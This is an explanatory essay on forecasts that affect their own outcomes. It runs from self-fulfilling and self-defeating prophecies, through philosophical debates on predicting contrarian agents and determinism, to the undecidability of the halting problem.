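# When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

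## How a forecast can affect its own outcome

Some forecasts help to cause or prevent the event they describe, while others, such as the predicted date of an eclipse, have no effect on it. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make the bank fail. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on one route may fill that route with drivers. Philosophers of science call such forecasts reflexive, and machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the source of the traffic example, traces the concern behind the term to the economics of the 1920s.

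The simplest case, which a beginner could program, is a box with a red light and a green light. Somebody types in a prediction of which light the box will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a "perfectly mundane type of system", since it only turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs. Philosophers call such a box a counterpredictive device. The broader term "contrarian agent" also covers people who learn a prediction of their own action and do the opposite.

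A predictor is any person, machine or institution that states in advance what will happen. If a predictor has to type its prediction into the box, the prediction will be false whether it types "red" or "green". Yet the box follows a simple, fixed rule, so a bystander who sees somebody type "red" knows that green comes next. The bystander will be right every time, as long as their prediction never reaches the box.

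*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) adds a default answer for the predictor to give when it finds no correct one. If the default is "red", everyone, including the predictor, can work out beforehand that the predictor will type "red" and the box will flash green. The predictor can therefore know what the box will do but still be unable to enter a correct prediction, because typing "green" would make the box flash red.

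### One student, several forecasts

People seldom behave like the box, and their reactions usually vary in degree. A forecast is private if nobody who can affect the outcome knows about it. For example, a statistician at the education ministry might calculate from old marks that a student has a 60% chance of failing an exam in June, and tell nobody. A forecast in the teacher's own diary would not be private, because the teacher sets the exercises and marks the exam. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, an article about predictions that people make in order to act on them, distinguishes two ways the teacher's expectation can affect the result. It may change the teaching, and so what the student learns, or it may change the grade the teacher gives to the same essay. A multiple-choice exam with an agreed answer key prevents the effect on grading, but the expectation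 can still affect the teaching.

A public forecast is one known to people whose actions affect the outcome. Suppose a teacher tells a student, "You have a 60% chance of failing." The student's response function *f* gives, for each forecast *p* the teacher might announce, the probability *f*(*p*) that the student fails after hearing it. Suppose higher forecasts make the student work harder, with *f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and that hearing "0%" has the same effect as hearing nothing. The forecast of 60% would then be accurate if the teacher kept it private, but announcing it lowers the risk to 0.6 − 0.3, or 30%, so the announced figure is twice the actual risk. This is a self-defeating forecast, one whose publication makes it false or less accurate.

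If the teacher had said 40%, the risk after the announcement would have been 0.6 − 0.2, which is also 40%. A forecast with *f*(*p*) = *p* is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it. To find it, the teacher has to know the response function as well as the student's marks.

Other students lose heart. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an anxious student who is sure of failing, spends more time worrying than studying, and then does poorly on the exam. Suppose this student's response function is *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so the risk of failing is 30% if nobody says anything. If a teacher misjudges the student and announces a risk of 60%, the risk becomes exactly 60%. This is a self-fulfilling forecast, one whose publication helps to make it true. If the teacher told a hundred such students "60%", about sixty would fail and the teacher's record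 would look excellent, although only about thirty would have failed if the teacher had said nothing.

The accurate private figure of 30% does worse when the teacher announces it, because the announcement raises the risk to 45%. Publishing the forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely but the forecast less accurate. This can happen whenever forecasts are probabilities rather than plain statements that something will occur.

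### Influence, error and the case with no right answer

Discussions of the subject often confuse three situations: a forecast changes the outcome, a forecast changes the outcome enough to become wrong, and every possible forecast would be wrong. The differences are clearest if the teacher may say only "you will fail" or "you will pass". A student can then respond in exactly four ways, because each of the two announcements can lead to either result.

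| The student | Teacher says "you will fail" | Teacher says "you will pass" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes no notice, and is heading for failure | fails | fails | "fail" |
| works harder after any word from the teacher | passes | passes | "pass" |
| believes the teacher and acts accordingly | fails | passes | both |
| sets out to prove the teacher wrong | passes | fails | neither |

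Suppose the believing student would have passed without any comment. The warning then causes the student to fail, so a forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. The student who works harder after any comment passes despite the warning, but the teacher could have correctly said "you will pass." Only the student who always does the opposite of what the teacher predicts leaves the teacher with no correct forecast to make, which is the same problem as the box with the two lights.

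Only this last case is strictly a paradox, and even it needs a further premise. Rummens and Cuypers write the predictor's task as an equation. The prediction P must equal the action A, but the device makes A equal to not-P, so the predictor must solve P = not-P, which has no solution. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that this unsolvable task leads to a contradiction only if one also holds that an infallible predictor and a working device can exist together, with the prediction fed into the device. People are tempted to hold this because of determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix every later state.

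### Jonah, Morgenstern and Merton

The best-known self-defeating forecast is in the Book of Jonah, where God sends the prophet to announce the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants hear the message and mend their ways, and God spares the city. The prediction failed because it worked as a warning. We don't know from the story what would have happened if Jonah had announced instead that the city would survive. If the inhabitants would then have carried on as before and perished, no unconditional announcement of the city's fate could have been right, as with the box. If they would have reformed anyway, the announcement that the city would survive would have been true, but Jonah was sent to deliver a different one.

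The economist Oskar Morgenstern brought the problem into social science in 1928. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that many economists of the time hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods, and that Morgenstern thought this was hopeless. He argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would necessarily invalidate it. But a forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. The student with the 40% fixed point reacts to every warning, yet one warning is still correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how economists made essentially this reply in 1954.

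One of Morgenstern's examples does have the harder structure. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Moriarty by train and can ride to Dover or get off at an earlier station. If Holmes works out which stop Moriarty expects, he has reason to choose the other, but Moriarty can anticipate that in turn, and so on without end.

Merton gave a general account of such predictions in a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. His 1948 essay is about self-fulfilling prophecies and mentions the self-defeating kind, which it calls the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. It describes an imaginary bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to queue for their money. The queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with a false belief, and the danger is that events then seem to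 prove the believer right. He uses the idea mainly to criticise racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers had few other options and took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike. Merton's evidence that exclusion led to the strikebreaking is that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions admitted Black workers.

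The box shows that the pattern can occur with anything that receives a prediction and reacts to it, not only in human affairs. Merton also thought the pattern was peculiar to human affairs, since predictions of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. He was right about the comet, but the reason is that it does not receive predictions or react to them.

Later writers have changed the definition in two ways that affect which cases count. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, requires that at least some of those involved mistake the order of cause and effect, as when a teacher takes a student's success as proof of a talent that was there all along. This excludes British drivers who keep left because they expect others to, since they know why the expectation holds. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* drops the requirement that the belief be false at first.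 A prediction of success may lead a teacher to set harder work, and the student may succeed because of it, even though the student would otherwise have found another motivation and succeeded. Under this definition, the prediction is still self-fulfilling, just as a bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one.

### Kopec's definition in probabilities

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, would not count that student, because the prediction made no difference to the result. Kopec mainly tries to reopen a subject that philosophers of science debated in the 1960s and 1970s and then dropped. The prevailing view was that reflexive predictions raise problems that are either minor or easy to avoid, which Kopec attributes to too narrow a definition. In 1973 George Romanos called a prediction reflexive if the way it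 is stated and spread is a causal factor in its coming true or false. By "causal factor" he meant that spreading the prediction is, in the circumstances, sufficient for the result. In a tidied version of this definition, Kopec calls a prediction strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to switch it from true to false or from false to true.

An election example shows what the older definition leaves out. Among voters who have made up their minds, Smith leads Jones by nine votes. Ten more voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins favour Jones, so Jones's chance of winning is 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and a bandwagon effect brings out 18 more voters for Jones. Smith now wins only if all ten coins favour Smith, so Jones's chance rises to 1,023 in 1,024. The forecast has made a Jones win almost certain, but the older definition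 does not count it as reflexive, because there is still a small chance that the broadcast will leave the winner unchanged.

Kopec therefore defines a weakly reflexive prediction as one whose dissemination changes the probability of the predicted event from what it would otherwise be. The prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if the probability rises and weakly self-frustrating if it falls. The effect can be large or small, which suits predictions about people. The definition covers statements such as "Jones will win" but not "Jones has a 90% chance", which Kopec sets aside as needing separate tools. The anxious student whose risk rises from 30% to 45% illustrates the difficulty. The historical account of the narrow definition is conjecture, but it is believable because a definition that excludes every prediction involving chance excludes nearly all of social science.

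Kopec also disputes that the problems are minor, and the argument affects what anyone can learn from a forecast that came true. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, choose between X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is true and 1/4 when it is false. A victory for X is three times as likely if the theory is true, so it supports the theory.

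Now suppose the voters do hear the prediction, and A responds by voting first and telling the others the result. If A chose X, B and C toss their coins as before, but if A chose Y, both vote for X. X then wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and is certain to win if it is false, so the victory the analyst predicted counts against the analyst's theory. Other reactions cut the ratio from 3 to 2 or raise it to 4, and a strongly self-fulfilling prediction brings it to 1, so that its success is no evidence for or against the theory. Kopec admits that the cases are highly unrealistic, but they show that a researcher who knows only that a forecast had some influence cannot tell which way to correct for it.

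### What could count as evidence

A string of successful forecasts is thus poor evidence about how forecasts work, and the literature relies on other kinds.

Thought experiments such as the box test whether a set of assumptions can all be true together. They can show that "some predictor inside the world can announce everything correctly" is inconsistent with "somebody can build this box", but they can't show how often people encounter such a box. Theorems can establish similar results for whole classes of response functions, such as which properties of *f* guarantee a fixed point. No proof can establish whether the reactions of real depositors or students have those properties.

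The cleanest way to test whether a forecast affects its own outcome is to plant one. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of the children in an elementary school at random and told their teachers that a test predicted remarkable intellectual gains for them over the next eight months. These children then gained more on an IQ test than the others. Because the children were chosen at random, the teachers' expectations are the natural explanation. Laboratory experiments also plant forecasts, with tighter control over who learns what. The effect in schools is real but modest. Biggs cites a pooled analysis in which, under the most favourable conditions, 63% of the favoured children scored above the median of the rest (50% would mean no effect). Biggs regards experimental figures as a lower bound, because subjects often suspect a trick and only half-believe what the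 experimenter tells them. That is reasonable for the strength of the effect, but an experiment cannot show how common false expectations are, because the experimenter supplied them.

Field data from Michigan schools indicate that teachers' expectations mostly matched pupils' earlier results, which leaves less room for self-fulfilment than the experiment might suggest. Where expectations did vary, they mattered a good deal for some pupils. Among African American students, the predicted grade rose from a C to a B+ as teachers' expectations went from lowest to highest. Such data are limited because nobody assigned the expectations at random. A teacher who sees talent and a teacher who creates it leave similar records, so statisticians have to control for earlier performance to tell them apart.

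Bank failures require the same kind of separation, and the data give little support to the field's most famous example, Merton's parable of a run that ruins a solvent bank. Runs did force sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, notably in 1893, but Biggs finds little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his parable, find that the banks that failed were already in worse condition than those that survived. Solvent banks could survive even a suspension because they kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances.

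## Thought experiments: a perfect predictor and a machine that does the opposite

Anyone who has to tell the box with two lights what it will do will get it wrong. This is puzzling only if somebody should have been able to get it right. The usual candidate is an imaginary being that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, later named Laplace's demon. It knows all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and it can calculate without limit. Laplace wrote, in a passage that Ismael quotes, that for such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain".

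Suppose that the demon is part of the world and meets a contrarian agent. The puzzle then rests on four assumptions:

1. The world is deterministic.
2. A predictor in that world knows the laws of nature and the past, and can calculate what follows from them.
3. Somebody can build a contrarian agent that works reliably.
4. The predictor must reveal its prediction to the agent before the agent acts.

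In a deterministic world, a predictor with this knowledge should be able to calculate exactly what the agent will do. But it must then reveal its prediction, and the agent will do something else. The prediction would be both true and false, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

It is hard to deny that a contrarian agent is possible, because Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, prints a short computer program that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. Giving up determinism does not remove the conflict either. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a being that receives information from the future instead of calculating it. If this being is always right and has to tell the agent what it has learned, the same contradiction arises.

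Letting the predictor keep the prediction secret looks more promising. *Logical and Nomological Obstacles to Foreknowledge of the Future* (Sayan and Çağatay, 2019) describes a person with an apple and a pear on the table who plans to eat whichever one the predictor does not name. Suppose the predictor writes "pear" on a card and seals it in an envelope that nobody opens until the meal is over. The diner eats the pear out of habit, and the prediction is correct. Secrecy is enough against a diner who has to hear the prediction to defy it, but the philosophers who first worked on the puzzle found predictors that would fail even if they kept their predictions secret.

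### A predictor that has to predict itself

Karl Popper raised the difficulty in 1950 without relying on an agent who wants to prove the predictor wrong. Physicists regarded unpredictability as new to quantum mechanics, and Popper wanted to show that classical physics already had limits on prediction. His predictor is a calculating machine, which is itself a physical object, so a complete forecast of the world has to include the machine. One of Popper's arguments borrows from the novel *Tristram Shandy*, whose narrator needs a year to describe the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. A machine that records its own state also falls behind, because every entry adds to what it has to record.

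Syrakos imagines a computer that predicts its own state at twice the speed of real time, so that after 5 seconds it has worked out its state at second 10. That state includes a forecast of its state at second 20, which in turn includes a forecast for second 40, and so on. After 5 seconds, the computer's finite memory would therefore have to contain its whole endless future. Syrakos concludes that a computer can predict itself only in the trivial case where it sits idle.

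Sealing the card in an envelope would not help here, because writing the card already changes the machine it describes. But Popper's argument rules out only a complete self-forecast. An office computer that displays "shutting down at midnight" is usually right, and it doesn't need a copy of its own memory to make that forecast. Predicting that a diner will eat a pear doesn't require knowing the state of every bit in a computer either. Popper's limit therefore does not explain why it is so hard to predict the diner's choice aloud.

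### An agent who copies the calculation

The contrary motive is central to Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). Scriven started from failed public forecasts, such as George Gallup's prediction that Dewey would win the American presidency, and noticed that a predictor can reveal a forecast without stating it. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver after seeing their record reveals a belief that the driver will have another accident. The driver may respond by taking more care and prove the agent wrong. Sealing a forecast in an envelope therefore doesn't keep it secret if the predictor then acts on it.

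Scriven then removes the disclosure. Suppose a predictor P has some information about an agent C. C knows what this information is, has time to calculate whatever follows from it, and wants above all to prove P wrong. Specifically, the value C places on surprising P must exceed the difference in value between C's best and worst options. If the diner values the pear at 5 and the apple at 3, the surprise must be worth more than 2.

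Suppose P's information is correct and implies that C will take the pear. C runs the same calculation, finds that P predicts the pear, and takes the apple, which contradicts the assumption. So P's information either contains an error or implies nothing about which fruit C will take.

Sealing the envelope makes no difference, because C never has to open it. Scriven considers this worse than ordinary self-defeat, in which the predictor can at least be right in private: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." P gains nothing by working out an answer and then reversing it, because C copies the whole calculation, including the reversal, and acts against the final answer. A bystander might predict that C will do something other than what P predicts. If C is choosing between two fruits, this leaves only one option, but with a hundred dishes on the menu it leaves ninety-nine.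 The bystander is also safe only if C does not care about proving the bystander wrong. Even if C does care, C cannot always prove two predictors wrong at once. If one names the apple and the other names the pear, and C must eat one of them, one predictor will be right.

C could also choose at random among *n* options, and P would then be right one time in *n* on average. Scriven points out that C then gains by having more options, and gives an example from the Cold War. If a country can defend only one of two cities, and has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there, its chance of stopping a bomber who picks a city at random is 37.5%. With five possible targets, the chance falls to 15%. But Scriven's theorem is meant to hold without any randomness, even if C is a computer that follows fixed rules.

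*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) pointed out a gap in the proof. P's failure is interesting only if P had enough computing power to finish its calculation, and C is sure to escape prediction only if C had enough to finish its own. But P has to calculate what C will do, including C's attempt to copy P, so the more calculation C can do, the more computing power P needs, and vice versa.

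Suppose, as an artificial example, that each side needs one hour more than the other has. If P has eleven hours and C has ten, P finishes and C does not. Giving C two more hours lets C finish but leaves P short. No pair of numbers lets both finish. Scriven's argument therefore has to assume that some pair of amounts would be enough for both sides, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it and take the contradiction Scriven derives as a good reason to reject it. If P finishes and C runs out of time, the card in the envelope is correct. If P does not finish, P has no prediction and can only guess.

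Lewis and Richardson grant that for any given predictor, some agent could have enough computing power to escape it, but Scriven wanted a single agent who could escape every predictor. Giving the agent unlimited computing power would not guarantee this, because the predictor could be unlimited too. The two would then calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

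This is a good reply to the argument about copying, but it fails when the predictor tells the agent the answer, since the box with the lights needs hardly any computing power to flash the other colour. Ismael likewise observes that a device that acts after hearing the prediction can still do the opposite, however much time and computing power the predictor has. Whether greater intelligence helps a predictor in other ways is a question for the theory of computation, which has its own impossibility results, such as the halting problem.

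### Predictions that the agent reads

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, asked in 1960 what the agent ought to believe. Suppose your brain is as mechanical as a clock, and an observer writes a complete description of the state it will be in at noon. If you read the description and believe it, the new belief changes your brain, so the description is no longer correct. The observer can allow for this and write a description that will be correct if you believe it. But that description will be wrong if you don't, so you would make no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay concluded that you would not be bound to accept any complete prediction of your choice, even though onlookers might be right to accept one.

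The student from the previous section with a fixed point at 40%, for example, has no wish to prove the teacher wrong, yet the announced figure is right only if the student takes it seriously. MacKay's argument therefore applies to more people than Scriven's, but it proves less about each of them, because the observer can still infer what they will do.

MacKay also denied that a single true account of the choice exists, valid for both the agent and the observer. Scriven thought this denial was unnecessary, and the envelope example supports him. If the card has "pear" on it and the diner eats the pear, the card was true, for the diner as much as for anybody else. If someone had read it earlier, the outcome would have changed, but nobody did.

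In a 1968 thought experiment, Alvin Goldman finds an old library book that records his whole life, including the part he has not lived yet. According to one entry, he will be reading a certain sentence in 18 minutes. He decides to prove the book wrong, so he closes it and becomes absorbed in a memory it has revived. Later, believing the moment has passed, he opens the book to check and finds that he misremembered the time and is reading the sentence at exactly the predicted minute.

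Some philosophers had argued that nobody could write such a "book of life" for a reader who was free to defy it, and that human actions must therefore be undetermined. Goldman answered that an author who knew enough could take the reader's reactions into account. The story shows that a person can read a true prediction of a voluntary act, try to falsify it and fail, even though nobody forces the result. But the reader in the story fails because of absent-mindedness. If a reader keeps track of the time and always does the opposite of what the book predicts, the author cannot write a true entry for that minute, and would have to leave it blank or keep the book from the reader. Goldman did not think this counted against determinism, which does not guarantee that everyone can have a book of life they could read.

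### Why the predictor never has all the data

Ismael argues that the problem lies with the predictor, and that determinism doesn't guarantee that one can exist. Determinism means only that the *total* state of the world fixes what happens later.

Someone might use Newton's physics to calculate where a billiard ball will be just after noon from a long list of earlier events. However long the list is, an object not on it could pull the ball off course. The list determines the ball's position only when combined with the further fact that nothing else exists. A predictor inside the world can't obtain that fact by adding more items, even if it goes on adding them forever.

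Special relativity limits what the predictor needs to know, but the predictor still can't learn all of it in time. Since nothing travels faster than light, only events in the region from which a signal could reach the box in time can affect which light it flashes. Physicists call this region the past light cone of the flash, because it widens the further back one goes. The prediction has a past light cone too, and it is always narrower. Suppose the predictor finishes one second before the flash. A signal from an event 150,000 kilometres away at that moment can reach the box half a second later, early enough to affect the flash, but too late for the predictor to have taken it into account. Shortening the gap between the prediction and the flash shrinks the region the predictor misses but doesn't eliminate it.

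Ismael rejects the natural assumption that the missing facts already exist and are on their way. In relativity, two events too far apart for light to connect them have no fixed order, so the distant event comes before the prediction for some observers and after it for others. Ismael concludes that anyone who knew the total state would in effect have information from the future.

A separate argument, about interference, is that even a predictor with complete data would have trouble predicting the diner's choice, because its announcement is one of the causes of that choice. To calculate the choice, the predictor has to know what it will announce, which depends on the result of the calculation. It has to revise each provisional answer to account for the effect of announcing it, and with a contrarian the revisions never settle. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael calls this negative interference and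 counts self-fulfilling prophecies as positive interference.

Sealing the card in an envelope separates the two arguments. The diner's choice no longer depends on the card, so the interference is gone, but the predictor still doesn't know what may be arriving from 150,000 kilometres away. Missing data therefore explains why neither a hidden nor a revealed forecast is guaranteed to succeed, but not why a revealed one is bound to fail when a hidden one can succeed. A hidden forecast can be right despite missing data, just as astronomers predict eclipses very well without knowing the total state of the world.

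### Time travel and the infallible soothsayer

Ismael also needs the data to be missing to rule out a contradictory loop like those in time travel. The philosopher John Earman described a rocket that can fire a probe into the past. It fires unless a safety switch is on, and the switch goes on only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires, the probe arrives earlier, the switch goes on and the rocket does not fire. If it does not fire, no probe arrives, the switch stays off and the rocket fires. A predictor that knew the total state of a deterministic world would create the same kind of loop without a time machine. It would have information that fixes the future and would pass it to a device designed to bring about something else.

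Such loops need not lead to a contradiction. The sensor may jam, or a time traveller trying to kill a grandfather may slip on a banana peel. But if people kept trying, something would go wrong every time, as though somebody had arranged the starting conditions of the universe to stop them. Ismael finds this unsurprising in a world with time travel, but it would be surprising in an ordinary deterministic world, because the laws there let people set up a box and a predictor however they like. Ismael therefore concludes that the laws must prevent the predictor from accessing the total state.

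Sayan and Çağatay imagine an announcer that is never wrong, a machine that appears in Central Park and answers questions about the future. People who ask it how they will die never die of anything they could have avoided. If the machine had predicted a train accident, the person would have stayed off trains and made the prediction false, so the machine cannot have predicted one. These people live longer than those who do not ask, even though some of them still travel by train. The machine only reports what it foresees, and Sayan and Çağatay can find no causal mechanism for this good fortune. They conclude that such a machine cannot exist unless people never learn its predictions.

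The story does not support so strong a conclusion. Sayan and Çağatay stipulate that the machine is never wrong, and the strange run of luck follows from that stipulation. Such a world would be very odd, which is a reason to think that we do not live in one, but that does not make it impossible. They themselves suggest that the machine could blow a fuse and make no prediction when faced with the diner, who will prove it wrong whichever fruit it names. A predictor can therefore be right in every prediction it makes and still be unable to make one about some questions.

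### Is there anything left to explain?

Dorst objects that the predictor only has to be right about the total state, not know it. Suppose a predictor in Newton's world collects an enormous number of facts and then guesses that there is nothing else. The guess could be true. The predictor then calculates which light the box will flash, types in the answer, and the box flashes the other one. Ignorance cannot explain the failure, because the predictor had the right information, if only by luck. Dorst adds that by Ismael's standard nobody could know that there is no gold cube weighing more than 100,000,000 kilograms, since that too is a claim about everything that exists.

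In another of Dorst's examples, an academic named Avi has made an educated guess about the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some time in the past. Trey, a jealous colleague, threatens to build a contrarian device, calculate from Avi's guess what the device will do, and feed the result into it. If Trey does this correctly, Avi's guess must have been wrong, and revising it will not help. Avi therefore has a reason to flatter Trey, which is bizarre because it makes the truth of a guess about the distant past seem to depend on a colleague's mood.

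Dorst's solution is to change the account of what laws are. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, laws only summarise everything that ever happens and do not make it happen. A listener can guess a melody from four notes, but what the melody is depends on the notes still to come. In the same way, the behaviour of Trey's device is part of what the laws have to summarise, so no set of laws that Trey used to make a false prediction could have been the true one. Dorst admits that the solution works only if facts about the future do not exist yet, which looks incompatible with some of our best physical theories, including relativity.

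Garrett and Joaquin think no solution is necessary. They imagine somebody who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, but adds that you will choose not to have eggs when you hear this. The claim is incoherent, and nobody would look to the laws of nature to explain why. They think the same is true of a perfect predictor meeting a working contrarian device, so they see no need to deny that a perfect predictor is possible. Dorst replies that an impossibility can still be worth explaining. For example, people who ask why an unstoppable force cannot meet an immovable object learn that there is no largest force.

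Syrakos offers an explanation that needs no new theory of laws, using a row of dominoes toppling towards the last one and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. The block props up the last domino in one slot but not in the other. The predictor knows all this, but must signal "it will fall" by putting the block in the slot that props the domino up, and "it will stand" by using the other slot. Described without the word "prediction", the task is to place the block so that the domino either falls while propped up or stands with nothing holding it. Nobody could do this, but the failure wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that dominoes are free or mysterious.

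The same thing happens in algebra. The equation *x* − 1 = 0 has the solution *x* = 1. Suppose the solver has to report the answer by adding it to the equation as a new term *p*, so that the equation becomes *x* − 1 = *p*. For the report to be correct, *p* must equal *x*, which gives −1 = 0. Reporting the answer this way turns a solvable equation into one with no solution.

Syrakos also considers a computer that simulates a room containing the dominoes, the computer itself and a mechanical arm to move the block. The simulation runs until the arm has to move. To continue, the computer needs the position where the arm will put the block, but that depends on the result it has not yet calculated. If it assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the arm will prop the domino up and that the domino will stand. If it then assumes that the domino will stand, it calculates that the domino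 will fall. Repeating the calculation never produces an answer.

This seems to answer the case of the lucky guess too. Suppose the guess about the total state is correct. That state includes the predictor, so a correct calculation has to include the predictor's own announcement. A calculation that ends with "red" leaves out the fact that announcing "red" makes the box flash green. The mistake is then in the calculation, and Avi's guess about the past may be true. Dorst supposes that Trey calculates correctly, but Trey can't, because feeding the result into the device is one of the events Trey has to calculate.

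Rummens and Cuypers express a similar idea by distinguishing external from embedded predictability. Determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of its future states. It does not imply that anything inside the universe could do the same, and they hold that this limit is more than a matter of ignorance. The domino example shows that the predictor's location is not what counts, since a predictor standing outside the row still fails because the rules require it to move the block. Syrakos notes that Rummens and Cuypers use "external" for a predictor that does not interact with what it predicts. In that sense, somebody in the next room with a sealed envelope is external to the diner's fruit, even though both are part of the same universe.

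### Determinism and free will

A deterministic world can therefore contain events that nobody in it could correctly announce to the people or devices concerned. This does not mean that determinism is false or that these events have no causes. Scriven made the boldest claim about unpredictability, but even he held that, quantum effects aside, an agent's action could in principle be explained exactly once it had happened. After the diner has eaten the apple, an investigator can trace the choice to the announcement and the diner's wish to defy it.

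Ismael draws a stronger conclusion from the argument about missing data: a complete state of the world fixes the future, but nothing that happened a definite time before an event fixes that event, so a person's decision remains open until the person makes it. This is harder to accept, because a slice through the flash's past light cone an hour earlier contains everything needed to fix the flash. No predictor could have gathered all the facts on that slice before the flash, but they are still facts about what happened earlier, and together with the laws they settle which light comes on. Someone who worries that the past determines our decisions will not find much comfort in learning that no single observer could have collected the evidence beforehand.

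The ability to defy predictions is a better basis for an argument about freedom. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, suggests that our ability to act against whatever anyone tells us we are going to do makes our actions free in a concrete, practical sense, and that deterministic laws leave this ability intact. Decisions also resemble self-fulfilling forecasts. In the 2019 paper, Ismael imagines asking a computer what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be true, so the facts do not restrict its reply. Likewise, you cannot be wrong about what you decide, because deciding makes it so. Ismael uses this to explain how "I'm going to be sick", a prediction, differs from "I'm going to go for a walk", which expresses an intention and helps bring the walk about.

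Scriven proposed an experiment to prove that he could defy predictions. A predictor announces which way Scriven will turn his head, left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. A sceptic might object that an omniscient psychologist would have named the direction he could not avoid. But with only two directions, even a guess has one chance in two of matching the omniscient psychologist's announcement, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This calculation assumes that an omniscient psychologist would have had a direction to announce, and Scriven's own theorem implies that there would be none. Still, the ability itself is hardly in doubt because, as Scriven says, it takes only a person who responds to "left" by turning right.

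For the same reason, the ability to defy a prediction proves less about free will than one might hope. Syrakos imagines a computer that simulates a person's whole body and predicts a trip to the fridge. On learning this, the person stays at the desk and watches videos. Syrakos points out that two light bulbs and two buttons can defy a prediction just as well, so the person could still be a physical system governed by laws, though Syrakos would like this to be false. The puzzle therefore supports neither the view that free will and determinism are compatible nor the view that free will requires determinism to be false.

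That verdict seems right. If the diner eats the pear and the envelope turns out to contain the word "pear", the diner would still have eaten the apple if told the prediction beforehand. People have long disagreed about whether this is enough to make the choice free, and both sides can accept everything in the story. Someone who always defies predictions is also easy to control. A host who wants to keep the pear only has to tell the diner, "You will eat the pear."

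## Proofs from computation and game theory: does more intelligence help the predictor?

No predictor, however intelligent, can correctly predict the box with two lights if it has to tell the box its prediction. If the predictor keeps its prediction secret, its success depends on whether the agent can work out the prediction, and computer science has an exact result about this.

Some computer programs stop, and others get stuck in a loop and run forever. Suppose somebody has written a universal predictor, H. Anyone can give H the text of a program together with an input, and H always finishes and correctly reports either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write a program D, which takes the text of any program as its input and follows two steps:

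1. Run H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input.
2. If H reports "stops", loop forever. If H reports "runs forever", stop.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so nobody can write a universal predictor. This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work.

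D computes the prediction itself, using its own copy of H, which makes it a mechanical version of Scriven's calculating agent. Lewis and Richardson objected to Scriven that the predictor and the agent might not both have enough computing power to finish. That objection fails here because H by definition finishes on every program and D has no deadline, so D can always wait for H's answer.

A deadline brings the objection back and can favour a fast predictor. If D has to act before it has finished copying H, the predictor can run D's program to the end and report what happened. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent can also escape an ordinary, limited predictor if it knows how the predictor works and has enough computing power to anticipate the predictor's conclusion. A predictor that reports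 only what it can prove will then make no prediction, rather than a wrong one.

The halting proof leaves many programs predictable, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Even D can be predicted by someone else. Suppose a weaker version of H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes fails to finish. When D runs this version on D's own text, either answer would be wrong, so the weaker H never finishes, and D runs forever, stuck on its first step. A programmer who follows this reasoning knows that D will never halt, although the weaker H can never report it.

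Any program with a fixed amount of memory is also predictable in principle. Its *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. But 300 bits, enough to store about 38 letters, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The halting proof rules out a single method that works for every program, and many methods that would work in principle are impractical.

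### Wolpert's theorems about any device

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit that applies however the predictor works, even if it is a physical demon with powers that no computer has. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version of the limit.

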